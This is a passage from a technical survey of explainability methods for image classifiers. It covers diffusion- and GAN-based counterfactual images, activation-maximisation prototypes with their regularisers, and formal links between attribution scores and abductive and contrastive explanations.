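An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers called a latent code, and a decoder, which turns the code back into an image. The search changes the code $z$ instead of the pixels:

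$$z^{*} = \arg\min_{z}\;\ell\big(f(G(z)),\,y'\big) + \lambda\,c\big(x,\,G(z)\big)$$

$G(z)$ is the decoded image, $\ell$ is the penalty for missing the wanted label and $c$ is the penalty for differing from the original. The decoder has learned to produce images like those in its training data, so it can't easily produce an arbitrary pattern of invisible noise. But Kirilenko and colleagues warn that the search can reach codes unlike any the decoder was trained on. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) adds that autoencoders tend to produce blurry pictures.

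Generative adversarial networks (GANs) give sharper results. A GAN trains a generator against a second network that tries to tell generated images from real ones. StylEx, which Lang and colleagues introduced in 2021, is probably the best-known use of GANs for counterfactuals. It trains a GAN to discover visual attributes that affect a classifier's decision and then changes them. Augustin and colleagues found its results impressive for small sets of similar classes, such as bird species. But the GAN needs retraining for every new classifier, and Lang and colleagues had not shown that the method works with the hundreds of classes in ImageNet. GANs are also often unstable to train and may produce only a narrow range of images.

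### A diffusion method step by step

Most recent methods use a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. It can generate a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, were the first to use one for counterfactuals. They tested their method, DiME, on CelebA, a collection of 200,000 photographs of faces, with a classifier that decides whether a person is smiling. To turn an unsmiling face into a smiling one, DiME works as follows:

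1. Blend the photograph with random noise, up to step 60 of 200. Fine details disappear, but the overall layout remains.
2. Obtain a clean version of the noisy image, because the classifier has only learned from clean ones. The original photograph serves as the first clean version. Later, DiME runs the diffusion model all the way to the end to get one.
3. On the clean version, compute a loss that combines the distance from the wanted label with the distance from the original photograph, and take its gradient.
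4. Remove a little noise from the noisy image, with a push in the direction that lowers the loss.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no noise is left. If the label hasn't flipped, give the label more weight and start again.

In symbols, step 4 draws the next, slightly less noisy image $z_{t-1}$ from a normal distribution:

$$z_{t-1}\sim\mathcal{N}\big(\mu(z_t)-\Sigma(z_t)\,g_t,\;\Sigma(z_t)\big),\qquad g_t=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\,\nabla_{x_t}\big[\lambda_c L_{\text{class}}+\lambda_p L_{\text{perc}}\big]$$

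$\mu(z_t)$ and $\Sigma(z_t)$ are the diffusion model's estimate of the less noisy image and the spread around it, $x_t$ is the clean version, and $\alpha_t$ is the share of the original signal left at step $t$. Without $g_t$, the procedure would produce some natural face that resembles the original. The bracket is essentially Wachter and colleagues' objective, and DiME even raises $\lambda_c$ in stages, from 8 to 10 and then 15. $L_{\text{class}}$ penalizes missing the label, and $L_{\text{perc}}$ measures distance using visual features instead of single pixels. DiME also adds a small penalty on pixel differences. Because the noise is random, repeated runs can give different smiles.

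DiME's counterfactual images were much more realistic than those of earlier methods. Realism is usually measured by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A lower FID means they are more alike. In Jeanneret and colleagues' comparison, DiME's smile counterfactuals had an FID of 3.17, while the earlier generative methods scored between 29.4 and 66.9. A face recognition network matched 98.3 per cent of the altered faces to the original person.

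DiME is slow, however, because each of its 60 steps needs a new clean image, which takes up to 60 denoising steps to generate. One counterfactual therefore takes 60 + 59 + … + 1 = 1,830 denoising steps.

A diffusion model doesn't rule out adversarial changes either. Augustin and colleagues estimate the clean image in a single step, which takes much less computation, and tested their method on ImageNet classifiers. When an ordinary classifier guided the process, a photograph of a ladybird hardly changed, yet the classifier gave the result a 99 per cent probability of being a weevil. They therefore added a robust classifier. At each step they take the robust classifier's gradient and, if its angle to the explained classifier's gradient exceeds a set limit of less than 90 degrees, rotate it to within that limit. A small step in this direction still raises the explained classifier's probability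 for the wanted class, and the ladybird now visibly turns into a weevil.

The picture then also depends on the helper. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* reports that, in a test of the method on 100 images, the two gradients were more than 60 degrees apart in 98 per cent of cases. The visible changes therefore cannot be attributed to the explained classifier alone.

### Masks, fixed noise and flows

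DiME often changes the hair or the background along with the mouth. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) therefore confines the changes to a mask. At each step it computes the classifier's gradient on the current estimate of the clean image and changes only the pixels with the largest gradients, the top 5 per cent for smiles and 10 per cent for most other tasks. The mask is in effect a saliency map that the method recomputes at each step. Like Augustin and colleagues' method, it estimates the clean image in one step, and the whole process runs more than 30 times as fast as DiME.

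Strong steering without a mask flipped every label, but the FID was 15.9. Adding the mask lowered the FID to 0.7, and every label still flipped.

*FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) stays at one intermediate noise level instead of removing noise gradually. At high noise levels, the search can change a lot but has little control over where the changes occur, and at low levels it cannot change the image enough. FiRe improves the same noisy image up to 15 times, using a separate network that predicts the clean image in one step, and stops as soon as the wanted class reaches a probability of 85 per cent.

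The results depend heavily on the noise level. On larger portraits from CelebA-HQ, FiRe flipped 99.9 per cent of labels at a level of 0.4, where 0 is the clean image and 1 is pure noise. At 0.2 the flip rate fell to 87.3 per cent, and at 0.8 the FID rose from 2.0 to 12.6. Stopping early left the flip rate unchanged, but made the pictures more realistic and changed fewer of the face's other attributes.

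FiRe produced 1,000 smile counterfactuals in 6.4 minutes, about three times as fast as MaskDiME. That time excludes training the clean-image network, which took 8.5 to 20.4 hours per dataset on four graphics processors. MaskDiME may well be quicker overall for a user who needs only a few explanations, since it can reuse existing diffusion models.

*CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, works on compressed latent codes and uses flow matching, in which a network learns the direction a noisy code should move to become a natural image. The researchers found that the classifier's push often points partly against this direction. *CLEAR* splits the push into a part that opposes the flow and a part at right angles to it, and weakens only the opposing part, by more when the conflict is stronger. Removing the opposing part lowered the flip rate for smiles from 99.6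 to 95.6 per cent. Leaving it at full strength kept the flip rate but raised the FID from 2.2 to 4.5.

Compression can also alter parts of the image that should stay the same, so as its last step CLEAR copies the original pixels back everywhere outside its mask. CLEAR ran 2.5 times as fast as MaskDiME and 58 times as fast as DiME. *CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) also uses flow matching but applies it directly to the pixels, with a flow that depends on the target class.

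The table compares four of these methods on smiles in CelebA-HQ. Face similarity is 1 when a face recognition network detects no difference between the original and the counterfactual.

| Method | Flip rate | Face similarity | FID | Split FID | Speed (MaskDiME = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 97.0% | 0.67 | 18.1 | 27.7 | 0.03–0.04 |
| MaskDiME | 99.4% | 0.94 | 2.5 | 18.1 | 1 |
| FiRe | 99.9% | 0.93 | 2.0 | 17.9 | about 3 |
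| CLEAR | 99.6% | 0.94 | 2.2 | 17.4 | 2.5 |

The speeds come from separate tests, and FiRe's test used smaller images, so it is unclear whether FiRe or CLEAR is faster. FID also favors methods that change little, because unchanged pixels are perfectly realistic. Split FID reduces this bias by comparing counterfactuals made from one half of the photographs with the other half. On split FID, DiME scores much closer to its successors, and the three 2026 methods score almost the same.

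Faces are also an easy case, since a smile changes a small area in a predictable way. On ImageNet, DiME flipped none of the labels between sorrel and zebra, while MaskDiME flipped 99.7 per cent and CLEAR 99.9 per cent. The region-constrained method of Sobieski and colleagues, which turned the zebra into a sorrel, flipped 94.7 per cent, but its pictures were by far the most realistic, with an FID of 8.0 against 32.5 for MaskDiME and 24.3 for CLEAR. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that noisy gradients can misplace MaskDiME's mask when there are many classes.

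### Editing concepts instead of pixels

Oueslati and colleagues build a layer of named concepts, such as "smiling" or "young", into the diffusion model. The user switches a concept on or off, and the model redraws the image. A gradient mask again limits which parts of the image can change. For smiles, this method had a flip rate of 97.9 per cent, against 99.8 per cent for a version of Augustin and colleagues' method that works on latent codes. But the total pixel change was 31 per cent smaller, and a face detector failed on 2.4 per cent of the results instead of 3.8 per cent.

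Oueslati and colleagues tried to add beards to female faces, a rare combination in CelebA. The comparison method flipped the label in 74.8 per cent of cases, often by adding unconvincing facial hair, while the concept method flipped it in only 1.3 per cent and mostly left the face as it was. Oueslati and colleagues count this as a strength because the images stay plausible. But a user who wants to know how the classifier responds to a bearded woman gets no answer, so the concept method sacrifices validity for plausibility here.

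Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, do without gradients at generation time. They take the embedding of an image, which is the list of numbers that a large pretrained vision model computes from it, and approximate the classifier by a weighted sum of those numbers. A counterfactual then needs only a formula, much as in the bank example. For a chosen direction $v$, such as one that corresponds to hair colour, the change to the embedding $z$ is

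$$\delta = -\frac{2\,w^{\top}z}{w^{\top}v}\,v$$

This moves the image as far past the threshold as it originally fell short. If only income may change, the same step would give the bank's applicant £25,000 more, twice the minimum of £12,500. A diffusion model then turns the new embedding into a picture. The method generates 12 to 64 counterfactuals per second, whereas DiME needs a minute or more for each.

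### Which flips count

A flip rate near 100 per cent can include adversarial examples, because an invisible change can flip the label just as adding a smile can. Bender and Morik therefore count a flip only if a second classifier confirms it. They train it from scratch to imitate the first, on the assumption that a noise pattern that exploits one network's weights won't work on another.

On this measure, DiME scored between 6 and 20 per cent, and FastDiME, a quicker variant, scored between 5 and 12 per cent. ACE, which starts from an adversarial attack and uses a diffusion model to make the result look natural, scored between 0 and 26.5 per cent. Bender and Morik's own method scored between 10 and 49 per cent. SCE, an older method that first smooths the classifier's gradients, achieved the best result, 92 per cent for hair colour, but takes about 50 seconds per image.

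These figures aren't directly comparable with the flip rates for smiles, because Bender and Morik used other tasks (hair colour and the brightness of a small square) and trained the classifiers on data with a planted fault. A second classifier may also reject a sound counterfactual because it is an imperfect copy of the first, and some adversarial examples fool several networks. Even so, the gap is too large to ignore. Guo and colleagues and the FiRe and CLEAR papers report only ordinary flip rates, and it would be good to know how many of those flips a second classifier would confirm.

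## How is a class prototype generated?

The distance penalty in a counterfactual search keeps the new image close to a photograph. A class prototype has no photograph to stay close to, so the program looks for the image with the highest score for one class, minus a penalty for unwanted properties:

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x}\; S_c(x) - \lambda R(x)$$

$S_c(x)$ is the class score, $R(x)$ is the penalty and $\lambda$ is its weight. Simonyan and colleagues used the sum of the squared pixel values as the penalty. The program solves the problem by gradient ascent, which means taking many small steps in the direction that raises the whole expression fastest:

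$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\big[S_c(x)-\lambda R(x)\big]$$

$\eta$ sets the step size. *Feature Visualization* used 2,560 steps per image. The result is usually only a local maximum, where no small change improves it, so a different starting image can lead to a different prototype.

Researchers call this technique activation maximisation. Erhan and colleagues first applied it to networks trained without labels. Nobody knows in advance which neuron in such a network responds to a given class, and a later team needed labelled images to find out. Simonyan and colleagues used a classifier trained with labels, so they could pick the output for the class they wanted.

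### Scores and probabilities as targets

Maximising a class score and maximising a class probability can give quite different prototypes. Suppose a model distinguishes zebras from horses by two features: $x_1$ measures stripes and $x_2$ measures a horse-like body. Its scores are

$$z_{\text{zebra}} = x_1 + 2x_2, \qquad z_{\text{horse}} = 2x_2$$

The scores can grow without limit, so we restrict the input to a length of 1, or $x_1^2 + x_2^2 = 1$. The zebra score is then highest at about (0.45, 0.89), in the direction of its weights, (1, 2). The softmax probability of "zebra" depends only on the difference between the scores, $x_1$, so it is highest at (1, 0), an input with stripes and no body.

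| Target | Best input | Zebra score | Horse score | Probability of "zebra" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra score | (0.45, 0.89) | 2.24 | 1.79 | 61% |
| Zebra probability | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 73% |

A prototype generated by maximising the class score shows what the class contains, including the body that zebras share with horses. One generated by maximising the class probability shows what distinguishes the class from others, much as a contrastive heat map does. Someone who sees only the first kind might conclude that the body matters most to the model, although it doesn't help separate zebras from horses. Most researchers maximise the score because it gives better pictures.

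### High confidence in unrecognisable images

Without a good penalty, gradient ascent produces images that people cannot recognise. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used gradient ascent to find images that AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, would assign to a class with high probability. They had hoped the images would be recognisable, but most were not, even though the probability reached 99.99 per cent.

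They also used an evolutionary algorithm, which changes images at random and keeps the best one for each class. When the algorithm changed pixels independently, it produced static. After 20,000 generations the median probability was only 22 per cent, but for 45 classes AlexNet gave some of the static a probability of at least 99 per cent. When the algorithm evolved regular patterns, the median reached 88 per cent after 5,000 generations. People who didn't know the intended class would not have recognised it in these patterns either.

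Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation is that a classifier only learns to separate classes. Its boundaries divide up all possible images, including those unlike any photograph, so the region it assigns to "starfish" can be much larger than the part that contains pictures of starfish. An image deep inside this region may get a very high probability even though it is far from every training image.

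The patterns still contained some information about the classes. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Many patterns repeated one element, and removing some copies often lowered the probability slightly. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features rather than the overall structure of objects.

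The patterns partly exploit properties specific to one network. When Nguyen and colleagues trained two copies of the same ImageNet network from different random starting weights, the copies agreed on the label for 64 per cent of the patterns. Both gave a probability of at least 99 per cent for only 6 per cent of the patterns. Training on the patterns as an extra "fooling images" class reduced the median probability for newly evolved patterns from 88 to 12 per cent on ImageNet. Fifteen rounds of such training made no difference for a network that classifies handwritten digits.

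Gradient ascent also picks up noise from the network's own layers. Many networks contain layers that shrink the image by skipping or merging positions, and *Feature Visualization* reports that these layers leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. Each step of ascent adds these patterns to the image. As with adversarial examples, many tiny changes can add up to a large increase in the score.

The resulting images are valid solutions to the optimisation problem, and they reveal something about the network. But most users want to know which *natural-looking* images have a high score, so researchers constrain the search. Stronger constraints give more recognisable images but make it harder to tell which parts come from the network.

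### Penalties and random transformations

The penalty on squared pixel values is the weakest of the usual constraints. If the score were a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights $w$, the best image would be

$$x^{*} = \frac{w}{2\lambda}$$

A larger $\lambda$ would then only reduce the contrast, so any noise in the weights would remain in the image, but fainter. In a deep network the effect is more complicated, but the penalty is still the same for noise as for a smooth patch with the same pixel values.

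Smoothness penalties distinguish rapidly varying pixel patterns from smoother ones. The most common penalty, total variation, adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of eight pixels that alternates between black and white (0, 1, 0, 1, …) has a total variation of 7, while four black pixels followed by four white ones have a total variation of 1. Blurring the image after each step has a similar effect. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several such constraints to get clearer pictures. Smoothness penalties and blurring also suppress real edges, which is a particular problem for an animal with stripes.

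Random transformations work differently. Before each step, the program shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly, so that it maximises the average score over many versions:

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[S_c(\tau(x))\big]$$

$\tau$ is a random transformation of the image. Noise that raises the score only when every pixel is in exactly the right place loses its effect after a small shift, but a stripe remains intact. *Feature Visualization* shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, changes its size by up to 5 per cent, and then shifts it again. *Probing the Probes* (2025) also uses random transformations, because plain maximisation still produces noise like that in adversarial examples.

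### Building the image from waves

An image can also be written as a sum of waves, from broad ones that describe large areas of light and dark to fine ones that describe detail. This is its Fourier representation. In photographs, broad waves are much stronger than fine ones. *Feature Visualization* therefore lets gradient ascent adjust the waves instead of the pixels, and scales them so that broad waves grow more easily:

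$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z)$$

$z$ contains the adjustable numbers, $w$ scales each wave according to its frequency, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into pixels. Every image can still be written in this way, so the best possible image stays the same, but the search takes a different route, which changes the local maximum it is likely to reach. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether the method constrains the result or only speeds up the search, because its images were still improving when the search stopped.

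Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found that this approach breaks down for newer networks. They used it to generate a prototype for each ImageNet class from a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. On average, the prototypes had far more energy in the high spatial frequencies, which carry fine detail, than real photographs do. Fel and colleagues did not see this excess in older networks.

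Their own method, MACO, separates each wave's magnitude, or strength, from its phase, which determines where its crests lie:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(r\,e^{i\varphi}\big)$$

MACO fixes the magnitudes $r$ at their average over a set of natural images, such as ImageNet, and optimises only the phases $\varphi$. The fine waves therefore cannot become stronger than they are in an average photograph. MACO optimises the phases because experiments showed that people recognise objects mainly by phase. Fixing the magnitudes also halves the number of values to optimise. MACO needs only two random alterations, cropping and added noise, whereas *Feature Visualization* used a longer sequence.

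Fixing the magnitudes also rules out some legitimate images. A close-up of a zebra's flank has unusually strong waves at the width of the stripes, and MACO can't produce an image with such a spectrum.

Fel and colleagues also apply attribution to the generated image. They average the gradients from all the steps to find the areas that mattered most during the search, and make the rest transparent. The viewer is then less likely to read meaning into parts that hardly affected the score.

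Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, had more success with the older approach, using adjustable waves and random transformations on three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. All four models produced red and black spots for "ladybug", although the transformer's images were more diffuse and lacked clear boundaries. Zhu and Cangelosi judged the images by eye, so their results don't establish how badly the older approach fails on transformers.

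### Matching real images and using image generators

*VITAL* (2025) constrains the generated image by bringing the distribution of the network's internal features for that image closer to the distribution for real images. It sorts both sets of feature values and moves each generated value towards the real value of the same rank, which constrains much more than the average and spread.

CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with text, recognised the intended class far more often in VITAL's images than in those of earlier methods. VITAL's images also did better in two user studies. But these results mainly show that the images look like the class. An image can look very much like a zebra because real images guided its generation, even if the classifier relies on a single detail.

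Image generators are the strongest constraint in common use. As in a counterfactual search, the program adjusts the generator's input rather than the pixels, so every candidate looks more or less natural. *Feature Visualization* finds that learned priors, such as generators, give the most photorealistic results, but warns that it may be unclear what came from the classifier and what came from the prior. Fel and colleagues consider it impossible to separate the two. They also left generators out of their benchmark because a generator scores well on realism almost automatically.

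*ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) uses FLUX, a text-to-image model, to generate images from the names of the classifier's classes. It then pairs each of the classifier's internal channels, which respond to particular visual patterns, with the class name that activates it most purely. Starting from that name, it adjusts the numbers that represent the text, with a penalty for moving far from the original. To explain a decision, it shows the images generated for the channels that contributed most to the predicted class.

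Purity is the channel's activation divided by the Euclidean norm of all the channels' activations at the same position. If one channel has an activation of 6 and the only other active channel has 8, the first channel's purity is $6/\sqrt{6^2+8^2} = 0.6$. If the second channel's activation drops to 0, the first channel's purity rises to 1. Like a probability, purity can therefore increase even if the channel's own activation doesn't.

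ProDG doesn't need the classifier's training data. Borycki and colleagues consider this useful in medicine and finance, where the data are often confidential. ProDG depends instead on FLUX's training data, so if an X-ray classifier relies on a scanner mark that FLUX can't draw, ProDG won't show the mark.

### Several prototypes for one class

A single prototype can't show every form that a class takes, so *Feature Visualization* generates several images at once and rewards them for being different:

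$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_n}\;\sum_a S_c(x_a)\;-\;\lambda\sum_a\sum_{b\neq a}\operatorname{sim}(x_a,x_b)$$

The similarity term compares which features occur together in each image, a measure borrowed from programs that copy the style of a painting. ProDG uses a simpler version, which generates two images for a channel and penalises similarity between the classifier's internal activations for them.

A single optimised image can mislead about what a neuron detects, so it helps to generate a varied set. For one neuron, a single image had two eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads. In a more varied set, some images had no eyes and one had upward curves, but they all had the texture of fur. Real photographs, including one of a spoon with a similar texture and colour, broadly confirmed that the neuron responded to this texture.

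The reward for difference can also add things unrelated to the target, such as stray eyes. Other methods get variety from the data, for example by grouping training images by the activations they cause and optimising one image per group. These groups are more natural, but they may be less useful for predicting how the network handles other kinds of data.

### Prototype Generation

Tagade and Rumbelow (2023), in *Prototype Generation*, keep the constraints weak and check afterwards whether the network processes the result like a photograph. Their method has three stages:

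1. Start with random pixels and adjust them until all classes are about equally probable.
2. Raise the class score for 512 steps, with a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels. Before each step, rotate the image by up to 180 degrees, rescale it by up to 30 per cent and shift it by up to half its width or height.
3. Record the prototype's activations in every layer and compare them with the average activations of 100 photographs of the class.

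The comparison uses Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two sets of activations have the same ranking and around 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The averages over all layers and 11 classes were:

| Compared with the class average | ResNet-18 | InceptionV1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Photographs of the same class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Photographs of other classes | 0.41 | 0.40 |

The prototypes were closer to the class average than typical photographs of the class were. A second measure, which also accounts for the size of the activations, gave a similar result in 55 of ResNet-18's 67 layers and 150 of InceptionV1's 223. A flute prototype made with the method from *Feature Visualization* had a correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.54 for the new method.

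These numbers are less impressive than they look. Every photograph has its own background and lighting, which move it away from the average, so a prototype can score higher than photographs just by lacking such details. Even photographs of the wrong class reach about 0.4, which leaves a narrow range for comparison. Tagade and Rumbelow also chose the transformations by testing 125 combinations on the goldfish class and keeping the one with the highest correlation. The test does show that weak constraints needn't produce the strange internal activations that critics had found with earlier methods.

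Tagade and Rumbelow also used prototypes to predict mistakes. ResNet-18's prototype for "academic gown" contained a prominent light-skinned face. They predicted that the network would do worse on dark-skinned people in gowns, and collected 50 photographs of each group. Accuracy was 72.5 per cent for light-skinned people and 60 per cent for dark-skinned people. With so few photographs, a gap of this size could easily be due to chance.

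Their second prediction has better support. The prototype for "mortarboard", the square academic cap, had a much fainter face than the prototype for "academic gown", so they expected the network to confuse a mortarboard with a gown when a face was visible. Accuracy on mortarboards fell from 92.3 per cent in pictures without a face to 70.5 per cent in pictures with one. The average probability of "academic gown" rose from 0.05 to 0.25, although none of the pictures contained a gown.

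Tagade and Rumbelow accept that they have no guarantee of informative prototypes for every network, and critics have proved that no such guarantee is possible without strong assumptions about the network. According to *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), Tagade and Rumbelow later replaced the class score with an objective based on cosine similarity, which compares the directions of vectors and ignores their size. Maximising the class score had tended to bring out the strongest natural features and obscure subtler ones, such as planted faults.

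### Sampling from a distribution

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose to stop looking for a maximum. They ask instead how the mix of natural images would have to change for a chosen activation $s(x)$ to reach a certain average. Of all the distributions with that average, they choose the one closest to the natural distribution $p(x)$, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The solution is

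$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the change and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose 90 per cent of natural images have an activation of 0, 9 per cent have 1, and 1 per cent have 3. With $\beta = 1$, the last group's share rises from 1 to 15 per cent, and with $\beta = 2$ to 72 per cent. An image that never occurs in nature has $p(x) = 0$ and can't appear, however high its activation. Samples from $q$ also vary without a separate diversity term.

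*Feature Visualization* calls the class probability a "very principled" target when the generative prior is strong, and the formula also helps explain why. If $s(x)$ is the log of the class probability and $\beta = 1$, then $q(x)$ is proportional to $p(x)P(c \mid x)$. By Bayes' rule, $q$ is then the distribution of natural images of class $c$, as the classifier defines the class.

Zhou and colleagues compare their approach with showing real images whose activation exceeds a threshold. Many of these images barely exceed it, so a slightly different threshold can change the selection. In a two-dimensional toy example, both approaches reached an average activation of 7, but the distance from the original distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.51 for their approach and 0.62 for thresholding.

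For real images, $p(x)$ is unknown, so Zhou and colleagues approximate it with a diffusion model and push each denoising step towards a higher activation. The diffusion model's gaps and biases still affect the images. Zhou and colleagues avoid text prompts, arguing that a prompt can't describe everything a feature responds to. This objection may apply less to ProDG than to methods that search for words, because ProDG directly adjusts the numbers that represent the text.

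### Learned features in transformers and diffusion models

The same search works for targets other than classes, but single neurons are often poor targets. *Feature Visualization* found one that responded to cats, foxes and cars. Many researchers therefore first train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that expresses the activations of a larger one as a combination of a few learned features, each ideally standing for one concept. Zhou and colleagues applied their sampling method to such features in the vision model DINOv3.

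In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) used activation maximisation on a ResNet-18 feature associated with golf balls. The image developed from noise into circles and then into objects with a golf ball's dimpled surface. Flovik also edited the network's weights to test whether such features affect its decisions. Suppressing the main "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches to almost zero and had little effect on other classes. This is stronger evidence than a convincing picture because it shows that the network relies on the feature to recognise churches.

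In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) applied the method to an image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5. They optimised a compressed image at the denoising steps where the chosen feature is most active. Penalties and random transformations weren't enough to prevent noise. The optimisation also needed a good starting image, which they generated with the feature amplified.

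Single channels gave confusing results, such as a mixture of eyes, noses, paws and feathers. Many of the autoencoder's features were clearer. One produced coloured strokes from the top left to the bottom right. The training images that activated it had different subjects and shared only this diagonal composition, which would have been hard to notice from the images alone.

Szokalski and Modrzejewski judged the images by eye because there is no accepted measure of how interpretable they are. The optimised images drove the diagonal feature to an activation of up to 10.6, whereas its maximum in normal use was between 3 and 4. These images show what activates the feature most, which may differ from what activates it when the generator produces an ordinary image.

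## Can one kind of explanation be derived from the other?

Four small models show that changing the part of an input highlighted in a heat map doesn't always change the decision, and that relevance scores can't be derived from a counterfactual. *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals* (Ye, Nair and Durrett, 2021) points out that people who look at a heat map may assume that changing the highlighted part would change the decision. A heat map would already contain the information in a counterfactual only if this were always true.

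### Two pairs of models

Each model takes two features between 0 and 1 and decides "yes" if its output is 0.5 or more:

$$A = x_1x_2, \qquad B = x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$$

$$C = 0.6x_1 + 0.4x_2, \qquad D = 0.4 + 0.6x_1$$

The input is (1, 1), where all four models return 1, and the baseline is (0, 0).

Models A and B have the same relevance scores. A is the multiplying model from earlier, for which Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both give (0.5, 0.5). In B, whichever feature is added first raises the output by 1 and the second adds 0, so the Shapley values are also (0.5, 0.5). Integrated Gradients gives the same scores for B, because the gradient for each feature falls evenly from 1 to 0 along the path. A class prototype may not distinguish the models either, since (1, 1) maximises both.

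Their counterfactuals differ. Lowering either feature to just under 0.5 flips A's decision. In B, lowering one feature has no effect while the other stays at 1, so a counterfactual has to lower both, for example to just under 0.29 each.

Conversely, C and D have the same smallest counterfactual by Manhattan distance but different relevance scores. The counterfactual lowers $x_1$ to just under 1/6 and leaves $x_2$ unchanged. The relevance scores are (0.6, 0.4) for C and (0.6, 0) for D, which does not use $x_2$.

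With Euclidean distance, C and D would have different nearest counterfactuals, because C's would lower $x_2$ as well. But even a complete list of counterfactuals wouldn't determine the relevance scores. Suppose another model returns 1 whenever C decides "yes" and 0 otherwise. It makes the same decision as C on every input, so it has the same counterfactuals, yet its Shapley values are (1, 0) instead of (0.6, 0.4). The values differ because relevance scores depend on where the decision changes and also on how large the output is elsewhere.

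Neither kind of explanation therefore determines the other. An impossibility theorem extends the claim that attributions do not determine synthesized explanations to a large class of attribution methods.

### An exact relation between sets of features

There is an exact relation if we replace relevance scores and generated inputs with sets of features. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, define two kinds of set for a given input:

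- A guaranteeing set (they call it an abductive explanation) fixes the decision. As long as its features keep their values, the decision stays the same whatever the other features are.
- A flipping set (a contrastive explanation) can change the decision. Some new values for its features produce a different decision while all other features stay as they are.

Both must be minimal, which means that no smaller set inside them would do.

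Ignatiev and colleagues prove that the guaranteeing sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the flipping sets, and vice versa. A hitting set of several sets shares at least one element with each of them. If we fix at least one feature from every flipping set, no complete flipping set is free to change, so the decision can't change. But if the fixed features miss a flipping set entirely, all the features in that set are free to change, so the decision can still flip.

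| Model | Relevance scores | Flipping sets | Guaranteeing sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0.5) | {x₁} and {x₂} | {x₁, x₂} |
| B | (0.5, 0.5) | {x₁, x₂} | {x₁} and {x₂} |
| C | (0.6, 0.4) | {x₁} | {x₁} |
| D | (0.6, 0) | {x₁} | {x₁} |

In A, a guaranteeing set must include a feature from each of {x₁} and {x₂}, so it needs both. In B, one feature from {x₁, x₂} is enough, so there are two guaranteeing sets of one feature each. C and D have identical sets because $x_1 = 1$ keeps both outputs at 0.6 or more. The theorem therefore connects counterfactuals with guaranteeing sets, not with relevance scores, which give a different answer about which features matter.

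The theorem implies that a feature belongs to some guaranteeing set exactly when it belongs to some flipping set (*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, 2022). A feature that can by itself flip the decision belongs to every guaranteeing set. Programs can also compute one kind of set from the other. Finding the smallest hitting set is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, but *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) reports that modern solvers can do it in practice, often faster than a direct search for the smallest guaranteeing set.

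The theorem applies only when a change to any other class counts as a flip. It doesn't cover flips to a particular class, such as from "zebra" to "sorrel" rather than to "horse" or "donkey". A flipping set also lists only the features to change, not their new values.

Ignatiev and colleagues also compared flipping sets with SHAP's relevance scores. They trained a tree ensemble to distinguish real handwritten digits from GAN-generated ones. For each of 100 images, they collected the pixels in the 100 smallest flipping sets, on average about 60 out of 784, and compared them with the same number of pixels that SHAP scored highest. The overlap was 40 per cent, compared with about 8 per cent expected by chance.

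The flipping sets also helped explain the SHAP maps. SHAP had marked pixels at the edge of the image, where there is usually no digit. Many of these pixels could individually flip the decision, probably because the GAN tended to leave a few grey pixels at the edges and the classifier had learned to detect them.

### Counterfactuals with a guarantee

The new decision in an ordinary counterfactual may flip back if anything else changes. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses guaranteeing sets to add the conditions under which the change works.

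Suppose a bank lends to anyone with both a high income and a steady job, and to anyone with a guarantor. An applicant has a high income but neither a steady job nor a guarantor. The flipping sets are {job} and {guarantor}. A steady job would get the applicant the loan only if the income stays high, whereas a guarantor would be enough regardless of income or job.

The method finds a flipping set and a new input, then computes a guaranteeing set for the new input. This set includes the changed features, and its other features are the conditions. In tests on 3,755 predictions from 21 tabular datasets, explanations changed about two features on average. For tree ensembles, an explanation took 2.1 seconds, and 58 per cent of the features could take any value without undoing the change. Listing every counterfactual with the fewest changed features was much slower and reached a five-minute limit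 for 428 of the predictions.

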